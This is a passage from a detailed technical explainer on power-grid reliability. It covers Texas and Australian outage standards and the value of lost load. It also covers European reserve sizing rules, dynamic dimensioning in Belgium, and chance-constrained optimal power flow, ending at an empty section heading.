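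### Texas limits frequency, duration and depth

The February 2021 emergency shaped the Texas debate. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers argued in 2023 that no standard should be based on a count of events. Under a limit of 0.1 events a year, a grid with one disaster on the scale of 2021 every decade would pass, while a grid with two ten-minute outages a decade, each affecting ten customers, would fail.

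The group wanted the commission to calculate expected unserved energy at different levels of reserve, multiply it by the value of lost load, and find the level above which more reserve would cost more than it saved. The group accepted that, after 2021, the commission might reasonably want more reliability than this level would provide, but with the calculation the commission would know how much extra it was asking customers to pay.

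The commission instead adopted a standard in August 2024 that keeps one event in ten years as the limit on frequency and adds two more limits. An event must last less than 12 hours, and the demand cut off in its worst hour must be less than the amount network companies can safely cut by rotating outages among customers. The standard allows a small probability of exceeding these two added limits. A simulated repeat of the 71-hour emergency of 2021 could satisfy the frequency limit but would far exceed the duration limit.

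The limit on depth exists because network companies can rotate only shallow cuts, switching one district back on after an hour or so and another off. When cuts are too deep, few circuits are left to swap, and the same people stay without power.

These limits cover the group's example but don't resolve its economic objection. The cost-benefit formula produces a single number, so it could not have set all three limits. The commission had to judge for itself how long and how large an outage Texans should be prepared to accept. The standard is a planning test. ERCOT must assess the grid against it at least once every three years, and if the grid falls short, the commission considers changes to the market rather than imposing a penalty.

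### How solid is the value of lost load?

The efficient number of shortfall hours is inversely proportional to the value of lost load, so any error in that value causes an error in the standard. With the British plant cost, a value of £8,500 per MWh would justify 5.5 shortfall hours a year, while £34,000 would justify only 1.4.

Researchers usually estimate the value with surveys, which ask people about outages that most of them have rarely experienced. The wording of the questions affects the answers, because people tend to demand more compensation for losing something than they would pay to keep it. Timing may also affect the estimate. CS Energy warned the Australian panel that the fall in its figure covered 2019 to 2024, years distorted by the economic response to Covid-19, and urged caution in using it for a standard meant to guide long-term investment.

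A single figure also leaves out large differences in how households, shops and factories value electricity. Even the same household may value it far more during a heatwave than on a mild afternoon. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers favoured the method but acknowledged that the value may rise as an outage goes on and that calculating it is partly subjective.

The Australian panel tested its result with three other estimates. One gave more weight to large industrial and commercial users, partly because it is uncertain how much customers will rely on the grid once more of them have their own backup. Another used values for one-hour outages, since rotating cuts usually affect each customer for up to an hour. The third counted only households, which are the most likely to be cut off. The higher the estimate, the stricter the resulting standard. The panel kept its original estimate but cited the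 uncertainty as a reason to move gradually.

That response is defensible, but it favors the existing standard, because inputs too uncertain to justify a move to 0.0035% are also too uncertain to show that 0.002% was right. The increase in turbine costs supports the panel's case more firmly because it doesn't depend on any survey.

### What an average leaves out

The 16 minutes without power each year is an average across Australian customers and over many years. In AEMO's outlook, a region that just meets the existing 0.002% standard might have a shortage about once in five years, averaging 10% of its usual demand for nine hours. That is equivalent to losing all demand for 54 minutes, or about 11 minutes a year over five years, which uses the whole allowance. If shortages stayed the same size, a 0.003% standard would permit one about every three and a half years.

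Regions with the same average unserved energy can have different kinds of shortages. In the panel's modelling, Queensland tended to have long, shallow shortages and South Australia short, deep ones. The standard also does not determine which customers lose power. Everyone shares the cost of extra capacity, but a shortage harms the districts that are switched off, and the panel accepted that load shedding affects customers unevenly. Multiplying unserved energy by an average value gives ten hours without power for one household the same weight as one hour for each of ten households.

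### Why the one-in-ten rule survives

Economists object that the one-day-in-ten-years standard ignores cost. In the PJM example, the implied value of lost load is higher than any plausible correction to the British survey would justify. Money spent on the last few megawatts of capacity might help customers more if spent on local networks, where most outages begin.

Engineers and operators have reasons to distrust that conclusion. The formula assigns the same cost to the hundredth hour of an outage as to the first, and it leaves out harm that spreads beyond the customers who lose power. In Texas, cutting power to gas facilities made the shortage worse, and many people died. AEMO has distinguished the impact of outages on society from their economic impact. The calculation also assumes that planners have estimated the hours of shortfall correctly. If their models leave out the worst weather,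 as short records often do, a grid built to have three hours of shortfall a year may have many more. A stricter standard provides some margin for that error.

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers sees unreliable models as a reason to doubt that a stricter standard would help. By its account, forecasts for Texas repeatedly predicted an outage every few years, yet in two decades of competition the state had never shed load solely because companies had built too few power plants. The causes each time were extreme weather and breakdowns. A stricter standard might therefore add plants that freeze along with the rest, when protecting existing plants against the cold would have helped more.

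Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to allow for model error and catastrophe within the standard or separately. A strict standard builds in the extra protection without showing what it costs. A standard based on cost and benefit, with a separate margin or emergency reserve for extreme events, makes that cost visible, although someone still has to choose the size of the margin.

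## Sizing reserves from the spread of forecast errors

A planning standard influences how much generating capacity a region builds, but the operator still has to decide how many megawatts of it to hold in reserve. The operator calculates this amount from the spread of past forecast errors, the chance of breakdowns and a chosen confidence level. European law also sets a minimum equal to the largest single loss, which can be higher than the calculated amount.

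### Combining errors and breakdowns

The operator starts with a record of past imbalances, the differences between how much electricity companies scheduled to produce or use and how much they actually did. Errors in forecasting wind, sunshine and demand cause many of these imbalances. Breakdowns cause others, but large breakdowns are so rare that a few years of records give a poor estimate of their probability. An operator can therefore remove them from the record and instead estimate their probability from each plant's failure rate.

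The operator then combines the distributions of breakdowns and forecast errors by convolution. For each possible breakdown, it calculates the chance that the lost power and the forecast error together exceed the reserve. It multiplies that by the chance of the breakdown and adds up the results. This assumes that breakdowns and forecast errors are independent.

Suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 300 MW. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so a 99% confidence level requires about 700 MW of reserve. Now add a 1,000 MW generating unit, with a 0.5% chance in any given hour that its loss has left the system short. If the operator holds *R* megawatts, the chance that it runs out is:

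0.995 × P(error > *R*) + 0.005 × P(error > *R* − 1,000)

This equals 1% when *R* is about 750 MW. The unit adds only 50 MW to the requirement because it fails so rarely that an operator can meet a 99% criterion without covering most of its failures. With 750 MW in reserve, the operator would run short in about 80% of those failures.

A rule that reserve must at least equal the largest single loss closes this gap. It raises the requirement to 1,000 MW and cuts the overall chance of running short from 1% to about 0.3%. The reserve is still enough in only half of the cases in which the unit fails, because the forecast error is as likely to increase the shortage as to reduce it.

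The confidence level determines whether the floor matters:

| Confidence level | Forecast errors alone | Errors and breakdown combined | After applying the 1,000 MW floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 MW | 750 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 99.5% | 770 MW | 880 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 99.9% | 930 MW | 1,260 MW | 1,260 MW |

At 99.9%, the permitted risk is only a fifth of the chance of losing the unit, so the reserve has to cover most of the unit's failures, including many that coincide with a forecast error. Adding the 700 MW for errors to the 1,000 MW for the unit would give a reserve of 1,700 MW. The operator would then be short in about one hour in 20,000, which is far safer than any level in the table and correspondingly expensive.

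### The European rule for restoration reserve

Article 157 of the EU's transmission law, Regulation 2017/1485, governs frequency restoration reserve, which returns the frequency to normal. In the Continental and Nordic grids, operators must use a probabilistic method and at least one full year of imbalance records, ending no more than six months before the calculation. The law then sets two minimums:

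- Restoration reserve, alone or together with the slower replacement reserve, must cover the recorded imbalances at least 99% of the time.
- Restoration reserve must be at least as large as the "dimensioning incident", the largest imbalance that could follow from the sudden loss of one generator, large consumer or direct-current link, or from the tripping of an alternating-current line.

Both apply separately to upward reserve, which covers shortages, and downward reserve, which covers surpluses. A 99% criterion allows imbalances to exceed the reserve for about 88 hours a year. Those hours do not necessarily lead to load shedding, because operators elsewhere on the shared grid also respond when frequency falls.

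Operators can lower the floor for upward reserve by agreeing to share reserve with their neighbours. In the Continental and Nordic grids, the reduction is limited to the gap between the largest loss and the 99% requirement, or to 30% of the largest loss, whichever is smaller. In the example above, the gap is 250 MW and the 30% limit is 300 MW, so the operator could hold 750 MW itself and rely on a neighbour for the other 250 MW.

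Belgium's operator, Elia, has used a much stricter level than the legal minimum. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) describes how Elia sized restoration reserve once a year. Elia funded the work and employed three of the six authors. To size the reserve, Elia took past imbalances, removed the effect of breakdowns and adjusted for the better balancing it expected from electricity companies. It scaled up wind and solar errors to match planned construction, and simulated breakdowns of every generating unit above 100 MW. It then combined the distributions and set the reserve at the 99.9% quantile, or at the largest power station outage if that was larger.

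For 2018 this gave 1,190 MW. Belgium's largest nuclear units produced about 1,000 MW each, so the statistical result was above the floor and became the requirement, as in the last row of the table. Elia contracted 969 MW of upward reserve to help meet it and counted reserve shared with other operators towards the rest.

Regional calculations follow the same pattern. ACER's *Decision 08 2026 RCC Sizing Methodology Annex II* (2026) requires the centres that coordinate neighbouring operators to calculate a minimum reserve for their region each year. For upward reserve, they must take the larger of the biggest incident and the probabilistic requirement.

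A reserve requirement is harder to estimate at a higher confidence level because fewer observations lie beyond it. Of the 35,040 quarter-hours in a year, about 350 lie beyond a 99% requirement, 35 beyond a 99.9% requirement, and only three or four beyond a 99.99% requirement. A single storm could account for all three or four. The problem is acute for the Baltic states because they joined the Continental grid in February 2025 and their older records no longer describe the system well. ACER's *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* (2026) gives the Baltic level as 99.9%, estimated from 12 months of data and chosen partly to match other regions. It adds that the level could rise to 99.99% as renewables grow. With 12 months of data, an estimate at that level would depend on a few quarter-hours or on an assumption about the shape of the error distribution beyond them.

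### Containment reserve and the 3,000 MW rule

Operators across the Continental grid jointly provide frequency containment reserve, the fastest layer. For decades they sized it to cover a fixed loss. Article 153 of the regulation sets this "reference incident" at 3,000 MW in each direction for Continental Europe, equivalent to losing two nuclear units at once. Each operator supplies a share of the total, and Belgium's was 93 MW in 2024, according to Elia's page *Volumes needs*.

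Article 153 also lets the Continental operators use a probabilistic method, which aims to size frequency containment reserve (FCR) so that it is insufficient no more than once in 20 years. Total FCR must cover at least the reference incident, so the method can raise the requirement above 3,000 MW but cannot lower it.

The operators' *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025) sets out how they will test whether 3,000 MW is enough. A computer simulation covers at least 200 years of the Continental grid, minute by minute, and includes three kinds of disturbance. The simulation draws breakdowns of power stations and direct-current links at random from their failure rates. It takes the other two kinds from past frequency records. These are brief swings around the change of the hour, when many plants adjust their output to follow market schedules, and longer deviations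 that restoration reserve was slow to correct.

The simulation converts each imbalance into a change in frequency. Containment reserve is fully in use when the frequency is 0.2 Hz away from its target, so 3,000 MW of reserve provides 15,000 MW per hertz. The operators count a "critical condition" whenever the lasting deviation exceeds 0.2 Hz, or when the frequency peaks too far from its target or changes too fast. If there is more than one critical condition per 20 simulated years, they add reserve 100 MW at a time and rerun the simulation until there is no more than one. They must repeat this process every two years.

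Frequency swings at the change of the hour matter because they use up reserve that a breakdown might need moments later. ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes* (2025), from a meeting between operators, regulators and industry, mention a dip of 0.117 Hz on 1 December 2025. At 15,000 MW per hertz, that would take about 1,750 MW of containment reserve, leaving 1,250 MW of the 3,000 MW that the fixed rule treats as available for the reference incident.

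Batteries can also make the fixed figure misleading. They respond quickly but may run out during a long deviation, and the simulation then removes their contribution. If batteries provided half the reserve and ran out, the same imbalance would move the frequency twice as far. In response to comments on a draft, ENTSO-E (2023) said the model could represent containment reserve supplied entirely by batteries and other sources with limited energy.

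Two hundred years is a short simulation for such a rare event. The target allows ten critical conditions in that time, but a random count that averages ten typically varies by about three. An amount of reserve that really allowed an average of 14 in 200 years, 40% more than the target, would still pass a single 200-year test about one time in six. The method requires enough simulated years for statistically significant results, so operators may well use more than the minimum.

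Failures that cause one another are harder to handle. The simulation draws each breakdown on its list separately, so a cascade like the British one of 2019 would rarely appear unless the operators listed it as a single event. At the December 2025 meeting, representatives of turbine manufacturers and power station owners raised a related concern about generation that disappears in steps over several minutes. The chair, from the regulators' agency ACER, said the coming revision of the regulation should consider their points.

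National regulators jointly approved the method in January 2025, and the last national approvals followed on 3 October, according to the slides for the same meeting, ENTSO-E's *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee* (2025). The operators added the method to their common agreement on 18 December, according to the amended version of ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019). That month they were still implementing it and had announced no new figure.

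Operators can respond to a poor result in ways other than adding reserve. ENTSO-E (2012) found that existing containment reserve might not be adequate while the market kept causing large frequency swings, but it preferred changing the market rules to buying more reserve. European markets moved to 15-minute trading periods in October 2025, which should spread the swings out. A power industry representative at the December meeting saw no improvement, although ENTSO-E reported smaller deviations that season than earlier in the year. Two months is too short to tell whether the change has helped.

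### Letting the requirement follow the weather

Elia's old static method set one reserve requirement for the whole year, even though the risk varies from day to day. When the forecast shows almost no wind, wind output cannot fall far below the forecast. When a large nuclear unit is already closed for maintenance, it cannot break down. A dynamic method uses such information to set a new requirement each day for the next day.

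De Vos and colleagues tested three versions of this on Belgian data. The simplest, which they call "outage-only", updates the breakdown risk each day, using maintenance schedules and the expected flow on the undersea cable to Britain. The other two also adjust the distribution of forecast errors to suit the time of day and the expected wind, sunshine and demand. One, k-means, sorts past periods into groups with similar conditions and gives each group its own error distribution. The other, k-nearest neighbours, uses the past periods most like the one ahead.

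All three methods then combine forecast errors with breakdowns and take the 99.9% quantile of the result, as the static method does. Combining them requires the whole distribution of forecast errors, so the researchers preferred these methods to neural networks that estimate only the 99.9% quantile of those errors. Direct estimates suit larger systems, such as Germany's, where losing one plant matters less. California's operator also estimates quantiles directly, while Australia's uses a measure of forecast uncertainty when deciding whether to warn of a shortage.

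The researchers trained the methods on data from 2015 and the first half of 2016 and tested them on the following 12 months, after scaling the data to the wind and solar capacity expected in 2020. They measured coverage, the share of periods in which the reserve would have been enough:

| | Static | Outage-only | K-means | K-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average upward reserve (MW) | 1,417 | 1,387 | 1,365 | 1,353 |
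| Range of upward reserve (MW) | Fixed | 1,364–1,418 | 1,270–1,616 | 1,208–1,616 |
| Average downward reserve (MW) | 1,251 | 1,237 | 1,204 | 1,205 |
| Range of downward reserve (MW) | Fixed | 1,140–1,252 | 794–1,593 | 698–1,693 |
| Average coverage | 99.93% | 99.91% | 99.90% | 99.89% |

The dynamic methods needed slightly less reserve on average and came close to the 99.9% target. The differences in coverage are tiny, since 99.93% leaves about 25 quarter-hours a year uncovered and 99.89% leaves about 39.

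The more important difference is when the uncovered periods occur. The researchers compared the fifth of periods with the highest predicted need to the fifth with the lowest. Static upward reserve fell short in 0.14% of the high-risk periods and 0.04% of the low-risk ones, a more than threefold difference that the overall average doesn't show. With k-means, the figures were 0.11% and 0.09%. The k-means requirement averaged about 40 MW more than the static amount in the high-risk periods and 113 MW less in the low-risk ones.

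K-nearest neighbours did less well on this test. In its high-risk periods, it needed 46 MW more upward reserve than the static method but achieved the same coverage, 99.84%. The results support the claim that k-means spread the risk more evenly, but not the researchers' conclusion that dynamic methods keep reliability at 99.9% "at any given moment in time". When the researchers repeated the k-means test with breakdowns removed and lower coverage targets, which leave more periods outside the reserve, they found a clearer advantage over static sizing.

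The savings were also modest. The two machine-learning methods would save an estimated €2.5 million to €3.0 million a year, but the system would cost €0.85 million to €1.1 million to develop and run. The net saving would be roughly €1.4 million to €2.1 million, or 2% to 3% of the about €70 million that Elia spent on reserve contracts in 2017.

Belgium's nuclear units explain much of this. At least one large unit was always running, so the system could lose 1,000 MW on any day, whatever the weather. In a 2027 scenario that replaced the nuclear units with smaller gas-fired ones, dynamic sizing reduced average upward reserve by 98 to 124 MW, about twice as much as in the 2020 scenario. Dynamic methods therefore reduce reserves more where forecast errors outweigh the largest single loss.

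Elia planned to begin with the outage-only version and test the machine-learning methods for at least a year before relying on them. It now publishes dynamic requirements for restoration reserve, while its share of containment reserve remains a fixed annual amount. N-SIDE, which sells such systems and worked on the Belgian study, reports in *Significant milestone for the Baltic Grid* (2026) that probabilistic sizing of restoration reserve went fully live in the Baltic states in January 2026. Its *How are reserves dimensioned in Europe?* (2026) describes a wider move away from annual and quarterly figures.

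### The same reserve, held at better times

An operator can also use dynamic sizing to reduce risk rather than the amount of reserve it buys. Researchers modelled this for the Nordic grid, where one type of containment reserve handles the small frequency fluctuations of normal operation. They assumed that frequency varies at random but is pulled back towards its target, with a strength that depends on the amount of reserve. After fitting the model to historical measurements, they derived formulas for the probability that the frequency goes beyond a limit. In the model, varying the reserve over time while keeping the same annual total cut that probability by up to 37%.

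A simple example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose that half of all hours are calm, with a standard deviation in frequency of 0.03 Hz, and half are volatile, with 0.05 Hz. If deviations are normally distributed, the frequency is more than 0.1 Hz from its target 0.09% of the time in calm hours and 4.6% in volatile ones, an average of 2.3%. In the simplest model of this kind, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is inversely proportional to the pull. If the pull is proportional to the reserve, moving a fifth of the reserve from calm hours to volatile ones changes the figures to 0.3% and 2.8%. The average falls by roughly a third, to about 1.6%, because calm hours have plenty of margin and cutting their reserve raises their figure only slightly.

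The Nordic result comes from a model, and 37% is the top of its range. It covers everyday fluctuations, so it is little help in predicting how the grid would respond to the sudden loss of a large plant.

### What operators give up

Under the static method, a power station owner knew a year ahead how much reserve Elia would need. Dynamic sizing requires daily auctions, in which sellers learn the amount only the day before. Daily auctions may attract plants that could not commit for a whole week or month, but De Vos and colleagues could not tell how a varying requirement would affect prices. On the riskiest days Elia would need about 200 MW more than the static amount, so plants able to supply the extra reserve have to exist even though Elia would rarely pay for them. The researchers still estimated savings when they assumed high prices on those days.

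A static requirement is too large for most of the year, and the spare reserve also gives some accidental protection if the operator has misjudged the risk. A dynamic method removes much of that spare reserve and depends on recognising dangerous conditions in advance. De Vos and colleagues acknowledge that information available the day before did not explain a significant part of Belgium's imbalances, and that the method might struggle with unusual events such as a solar eclipse. The legal floor limits the damage from such mistakes, at least while the largest possible loss is big.

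Belgium's regulator used to approve both the sizing method and the resulting reserve requirement each year. With dynamic sizing, it approves only the method, and the requirement changes from one four-hour block to the next. Checking whether Elia held the right amount on a particular evening requires the forecasts, maintenance schedules and software settings from the day before.

For Belgium in 2020, the better reason to accept all this was that a fixed requirement had been exposing customers to more risk on windy days than its average risk suggested. The net saving of 2% to 3% was a weak reason. The argument from risk becomes stronger as wind and solar grow and large units close, provided the operator keeps checking that the days it classes as high-risk really are the most dangerous.

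## Keeping power lines within limits with a stated probability

When wind output falls short of the forecast, reserve makes up the missing energy, often from power stations in another part of the grid. Power then flows along different routes, which may overload a line. An operator can guard against this by holding every line well below its limit, but that wastes capacity on most lines and may still leave too little room on a few. Researchers have developed an alternative that gives each line its own margin, just large enough to keep the probability of an overload below a stated figure. It has performed well on computer models of large grids, but no operator appears to use it to dispatch power stations in live operation.

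### Choosing the cheapest dispatch

Operators decide how much each power station should produce by solving an optimisation problem called optimal power flow. The solution is the cheapest set of outputs that meets forecast demand while keeping each station between its minimum and maximum output and each line within its limit. Operators solve the problem at intervals ranging from a few minutes to an hour, depending on the grid. The standard version treats the wind forecast as certain.

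Suppose a 100 MW line connects a coastal area to a city that needs 200 MW. The coast has a wind farm forecast to produce 60 MW and a gas plant whose power costs £40 per MWh. The city has a gas plant whose power costs £70 per MWh. The cheapest dispatch fills the line with 60 MW of wind power and 40 MW of coastal gas power, and the city plant generates the other 100 MW.

If the wind farm then produces 70 MW, another plant must produce 10 MW less, and if that is the city plant, the line has to carry 110 MW. When forecast errors are equally likely in either direction, a line scheduled exactly at its limit will be overloaded half the time. In *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012) found this in a model of the Bonneville grid in the US Pacific Northwest, where the standard dispatch gave two lines a 50% chance of overload.

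A 2014 paper in *SIAM Review* replaces each fixed line limit with a chance constraint, a requirement that the limit be respected with at least a stated probability. This suits power lines because an overloaded line takes some minutes to overheat, and the longer it stays too hot, the more likely it is to short-circuit and disconnect. Ideally, the constraint would cap the share of time that a line spends overloaded, but that would require simulating the grid from moment to moment, so the researchers cap the probability of an overload instead.

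Line limits are only approximate. *Chance-constrained OPF*, a 2014 presentation by Bienstock, Chertkov and Bent for the U.S. Department of Energy, points out that many important lines overheated and disconnected while well below their limits during the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada.

### Sharing out the response to wind errors

Between one dispatch and the next, automatic controls adjust power stations in proportion to the total error. If *Ω* is the amount by which all the wind farms together exceed their forecasts, each station produces:

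planned output − *α* × *Ω*

Here *α* is the station's share of the response. The shares add up to one, so the adjustments cancel the error exactly. Engineers usually fix the shares far in advance. Bienstock and colleagues instead optimise them together with the planned outputs, and the resulting shares affect how much room each line needs.

Suppose the wind farm's forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 MW. If the city plant makes the whole adjustment, the full error travels down the line. If the coastal gas plant makes half of it, half the error disappears before it reaches the line. With a 1% risk of overload and normally distributed errors, the choices compare as follows:

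| Share of the response from the coastal plant | Standard deviation of line flow | Highest scheduled flow | Room the coastal plant must keep in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 MW | 76.7 MW | None |
| Half | 5 MW | 88.4 MW | 11.6 MW |
| All | 0 MW | 100 MW | 23.3 MW |

The coastal plant can therefore free up the line if it can raise and lower its output far enough. Bienstock and colleagues also apply chance constraints to power stations, and make them much stricter than those on lines, so that a station almost never receives an instruction it cannot follow. Cost also limits how much of the response one plant can take over, because in their model a station's costs rise faster than its output.

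### From a probability to a margin

A real grid has thousands of lines, and a wind error in one place affects many of them. The researchers calculate these effects with a linear model of power flow, which engineers call the DC approximation although it describes an alternating-current grid. It assumes that voltages stay at their normal values, that lines lose no energy, and that the alternating voltages at the two ends of a line are only slightly out of step. In the model, the flow on a line is proportional to that difference in timing, so one extra megawatt from a given wind farm always changes the flow on a given line by the same amount, however heavily loaded the grid is.

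The flow on a line is therefore its scheduled value plus a weighted sum of the wind errors:

*f* = *f*₀ + *a*₁*ω*₁ + *a*₂*ω*₂ + …

Each *ω* is one wind farm's error. Each weight *a* combines the direct effect of that farm on the line with the effect of the power stations that respond. In the coastal example there is one farm, and its weight is 1 minus the coastal plant's share. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the flow is:

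*s* = √(*a*₁²*σ*₁² + *a*₂²*σ*₂² + …)

where each *σ* is the standard deviation of one farm's error. A weighted sum of independent normal errors is also normal, so the probability of exceeding the limit *F* stays within the chosen risk exactly when:

*f*₀ + *z* × *s* ≤ *F*

The multiplier *z* comes from the normal distribution and is 2.33 for a 1% risk and 1.64 for a 5% risk. The probability requirement becomes an ordinary inequality, in which the scheduled flow must be at least *z* × *s* below the line's limit. For a line with a 100 MW limit and a 5 MW standard deviation, the margin at 1% risk is 11.6 MW, so the operator may schedule up to 88.4 MW. At 5% risk the margin is 8.2 MW and the operator may schedule up to 91.8 MW. In the example, each megawatt of margin replaces coastal gas power with city gas power that costs £30 more per megawatt-hour, so the 1% margin costs about £350 an hour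 and the 5% margin about £250.

The margin varies with the shares that the optimisation chooses, because the weights depend on them. The inequality requires the square root of a sum of squares to be no larger than a linear expression. This is called a second-order cone constraint, after the shape formed by the points that satisfy it. The shape is convex, so any blend of two acceptable schedules is also acceptable. If costs are convex too, a computer that can find no cheaper schedule nearby has found the cheapest one overall.

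The derivation assumes that the errors are normal and independent. Bienstock and colleagues defend independence by noting that wind at 10 metres per second travels about 9 km in 15 minutes, so farms more than 10 km apart should not share fluctuations. The assumption is reasonable for gusts but less so for a storm front that arrives an hour early and makes every forecast in the region wrong in the same direction. If two farms each add 5 MW of standard deviation to a line, the combined standard deviation is 7.1 MW when their errors are independent and 10 MW when they are perfectly correlated. Later versions of the method include such correlations, which change the formula for *s* but not the approach.

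### What the network tests found

The researchers tested the method on models of real grids and on small standard networks. In the 2014 presentation's results for the Bonneville grid, the standard dispatch cost 235,603 in the model's units and left seven lines over their limits at least 8% of the time. The chance-constrained dispatch cost 237,297 (0.7% more) and kept every line within its limit at least 98% of the time.

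The results were similar for the Polish grid, where 18 wind farms supplied 20% of the power. Under the standard dispatch, two lines were overloaded half the time and another a third of the time. The chance-constrained dispatch cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200 and cost less than 1% more. These low costs are plausible because only a few lines are near their limits at any time, and the method only has to relieve those.

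A much larger saving came from a 39-node model of New England. With wind at 30% of supply, the chance-constrained dispatch cost 264,000. The standard dispatch overloaded five lines even with a 10% safety buffer on every line. It became acceptable only when the researchers cut wind to 5%, which raised the cost to 1,275,020. The result shows that margins suited to each line can work when a uniform buffer fails. The nearly fivefold cost difference is less informative, because the test treats wind as free and cuts it everywhere, while a real operator would curtail only the farms that cause the overloads. Bienstock and colleagues call the comparison crude.

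In the 39-node model, the stations whose output changed most were often far from the overloaded lines, so operators could not easily get the same benefit by adjusting the closest stations. Better dispatch also had limits. With line capacities cut to 70% to imitate a heavily loaded system, no schedule kept the overload risk on every line within 2% once wind exceeded 30%. In a 30-node network, that threshold was 10% wind with the farms in one set of locations and 55% with them in another.

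The Polish case has 2,746 nodes and 3,514 lines, and its optimisation problem has more than 36,000 variables. One leading commercial solver ran for almost an hour without finding a usable schedule, and another stopped without a solution after 31 seconds. The researchers wrote their own algorithm, which first leaves out the cone constraints. It solves this easier problem, finds the constraint that the solution violates most, adds a linear approximation of it and solves again. The algorithm needed about 30 seconds for the Polish case, because only a few of the constraints mattered.

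### Wrong forecasts of the uncertainty

If the operator underestimates the standard deviation, the margin will be too small. In the one-line example, if the true standard deviation is 25% higher than the operator's estimate, the 11.6 MW margin equals 1.86 standard deviations instead of 2.33, and the risk rises from 1% to about 3%.

Bienstock and colleagues made similar checks on the Bonneville model, using a dispatch designed for a 2.27% risk per line. Standard deviations that were wrong by 25% raised the highest risk to just under 6%, and an error of 25% in the average wind forecast raised it to as much as 15%. The highest risk doubled to 4.6% when they replaced the normal distribution with a strongly lopsided one, but fell to 1.3% and 1.7% with two heavier-tailed distributions.

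This last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers gave these distributions the same standard deviation as the normal one. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme errors account for much of the standard deviation, so ordinary errors are smaller and moderate overloads are rarer. But the extreme errors cause larger overloads.

### Small overloads and large ones

A standard chance constraint counts an overload of 1 MW the same as one of 40 MW. In the coastal example, the risk of an overload is 1% whether the city plant makes all the adjustments or the two plants share them. When an overload occurs, however, it averages 3.4 MW if the city plant adjusts alone and 1.7 MW if the plants share the adjustments.

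In *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies* (2015), Roald, Misra and colleagues proposed limiting the average of a penalty that grows with the size of the overload. If the penalty is proportional to size, the constraint limits the expected overload in megawatts, while a squared penalty gives more weight to the largest overloads. In their case study this reduced the number of severe overloads. However, the operator must choose a limit on an average penalty, which is harder to explain than a 1% chance of overload.

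Roald and colleagues also questioned the proportional response. It describes automatic controls well when errors are small, but after a large error the operator would manually call on slower reserves. Their version can represent this by making extra adjustments once the total error passes a threshold. This flexibility lowered the cost at the same level of risk.

### The risk that any line is overloaded

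When each line has a 1% risk of overload, the risk that at least one line in the grid overloads can be higher. If ten lines are scheduled so that each has a 1% chance of overload, and their flows vary independently, the chance that at least one overloads is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the same wind forecast error always overloads all ten together, the chance is 1%. An operator who doesn't know how the flows are related can say only that the chance is no more than 10%.

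A joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one line is overloaded. The simplest way to meet one is to divide the permitted risk among the lines. For a joint risk of 1% across ten lines, each may have 0.1%, and the line in the example may carry 84.5 MW instead of 88.4 MW. This is always safe but can be too cautious, because it ignores the chance that several lines are overloaded at once. Calculating that chance requires the joint distribution of all the flows, which has no simple formula.

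Most work since 2012 has used individual constraints because they are easier to solve. They also suit cases where the concern is damage to a particular line. If the concern is a cascade that could begin anywhere, the joint probability matters, and a grid that meets its individual limits may face a much larger risk than the stated figure. Similarly, Bienstock and colleagues limit the risk separately for each direction of flow on a line, so the line's total risk could in principle be twice the stated figure.

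### Normal, scenario-based and distributionally robust versions

The choice of what to assume about forecast errors can matter more than the choice of risk level. These are the highest flows an operator could schedule on the 100 MW line, where the standard deviation is 5 MW:

| What the operator relies on | 1% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| A normal distribution | 88.4 MW | 91.8 MW |
| Random samples, with 99.9% confidence | About 84 MW | About 87 MW |
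| Mean, variance and a single peak | 67.0 MW | 86.0 MW |
| Mean and variance only | 50.3 MW | 78.2 MW |

The second row illustrates the scenario approach. The operator draws many possible errors, from past records or a weather model, and requires the schedule to keep the line within its limit for all of them. A schedule with a true 1% risk of exceeding the limit would have about a 0.1% chance (0.99⁶⁸⁸) of staying within it for 688 independent samples. If a schedule does so, the operator can therefore be 99.9% confident that its risk is below 1%. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, although the flows in the table are for normally distributed samples. A real dispatch involves hundreds of decisions, and the number of samples needed grows with the number of decisions. The samples must also represent tomorrow's weather, and drawing more of them cannot ensure that they do.

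The bottom two rows are distributionally robust, meaning that the risk stays within the limit for every distribution that fits the stated facts. If those facts are only the mean and variance, the multiplier comes from Cantelli's inequality and equals √((1 − *ε*) ÷ *ε*), where *ε* is the permitted risk. For a 1% risk the multiplier is 9.95, more than four times the value for a normal distribution, and the operator has to leave half the line's capacity unused.

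The multiplier is so large because the inequality covers distributions that look nothing like real wind forecast errors. In the worst one, the flow has a 99% chance of being 0.5 MW below forecast and a 1% chance of being almost 50 MW above. If the operator assumes that the distribution has a single peak, the permitted flow rises to 67 MW. Bienstock and colleagues suggest another compromise, which assumes that the errors are normal but lets their means and variances vary within a chosen range.

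An operator with good records would have little reason to accept the 50 MW answer for routine dispatch over 15 minutes. The version that assumes a normal distribution is a more sensible starting point, with the standard deviation checked and perhaps increased. The cautious versions make more sense where data are scarce or an overload would have severe consequences.

Scenarios can also be combined with a fuller model of the grid. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Lagoa, in *Probabilistically Robust AC Optimal Power Flow*, warn that a schedule based on the linear model may not satisfy the true equations of power flow. The linear model also fixes voltages in advance, so it could not have represented the voltage rise that began the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Their method includes voltages and lets them vary between scenarios, while the planned outputs and shares stay the same. They relax the true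 equations into a convex form to make them solvable, but they can prove this gives the exact answer for only a restricted class of networks.

### Heavy tails in real forecast errors

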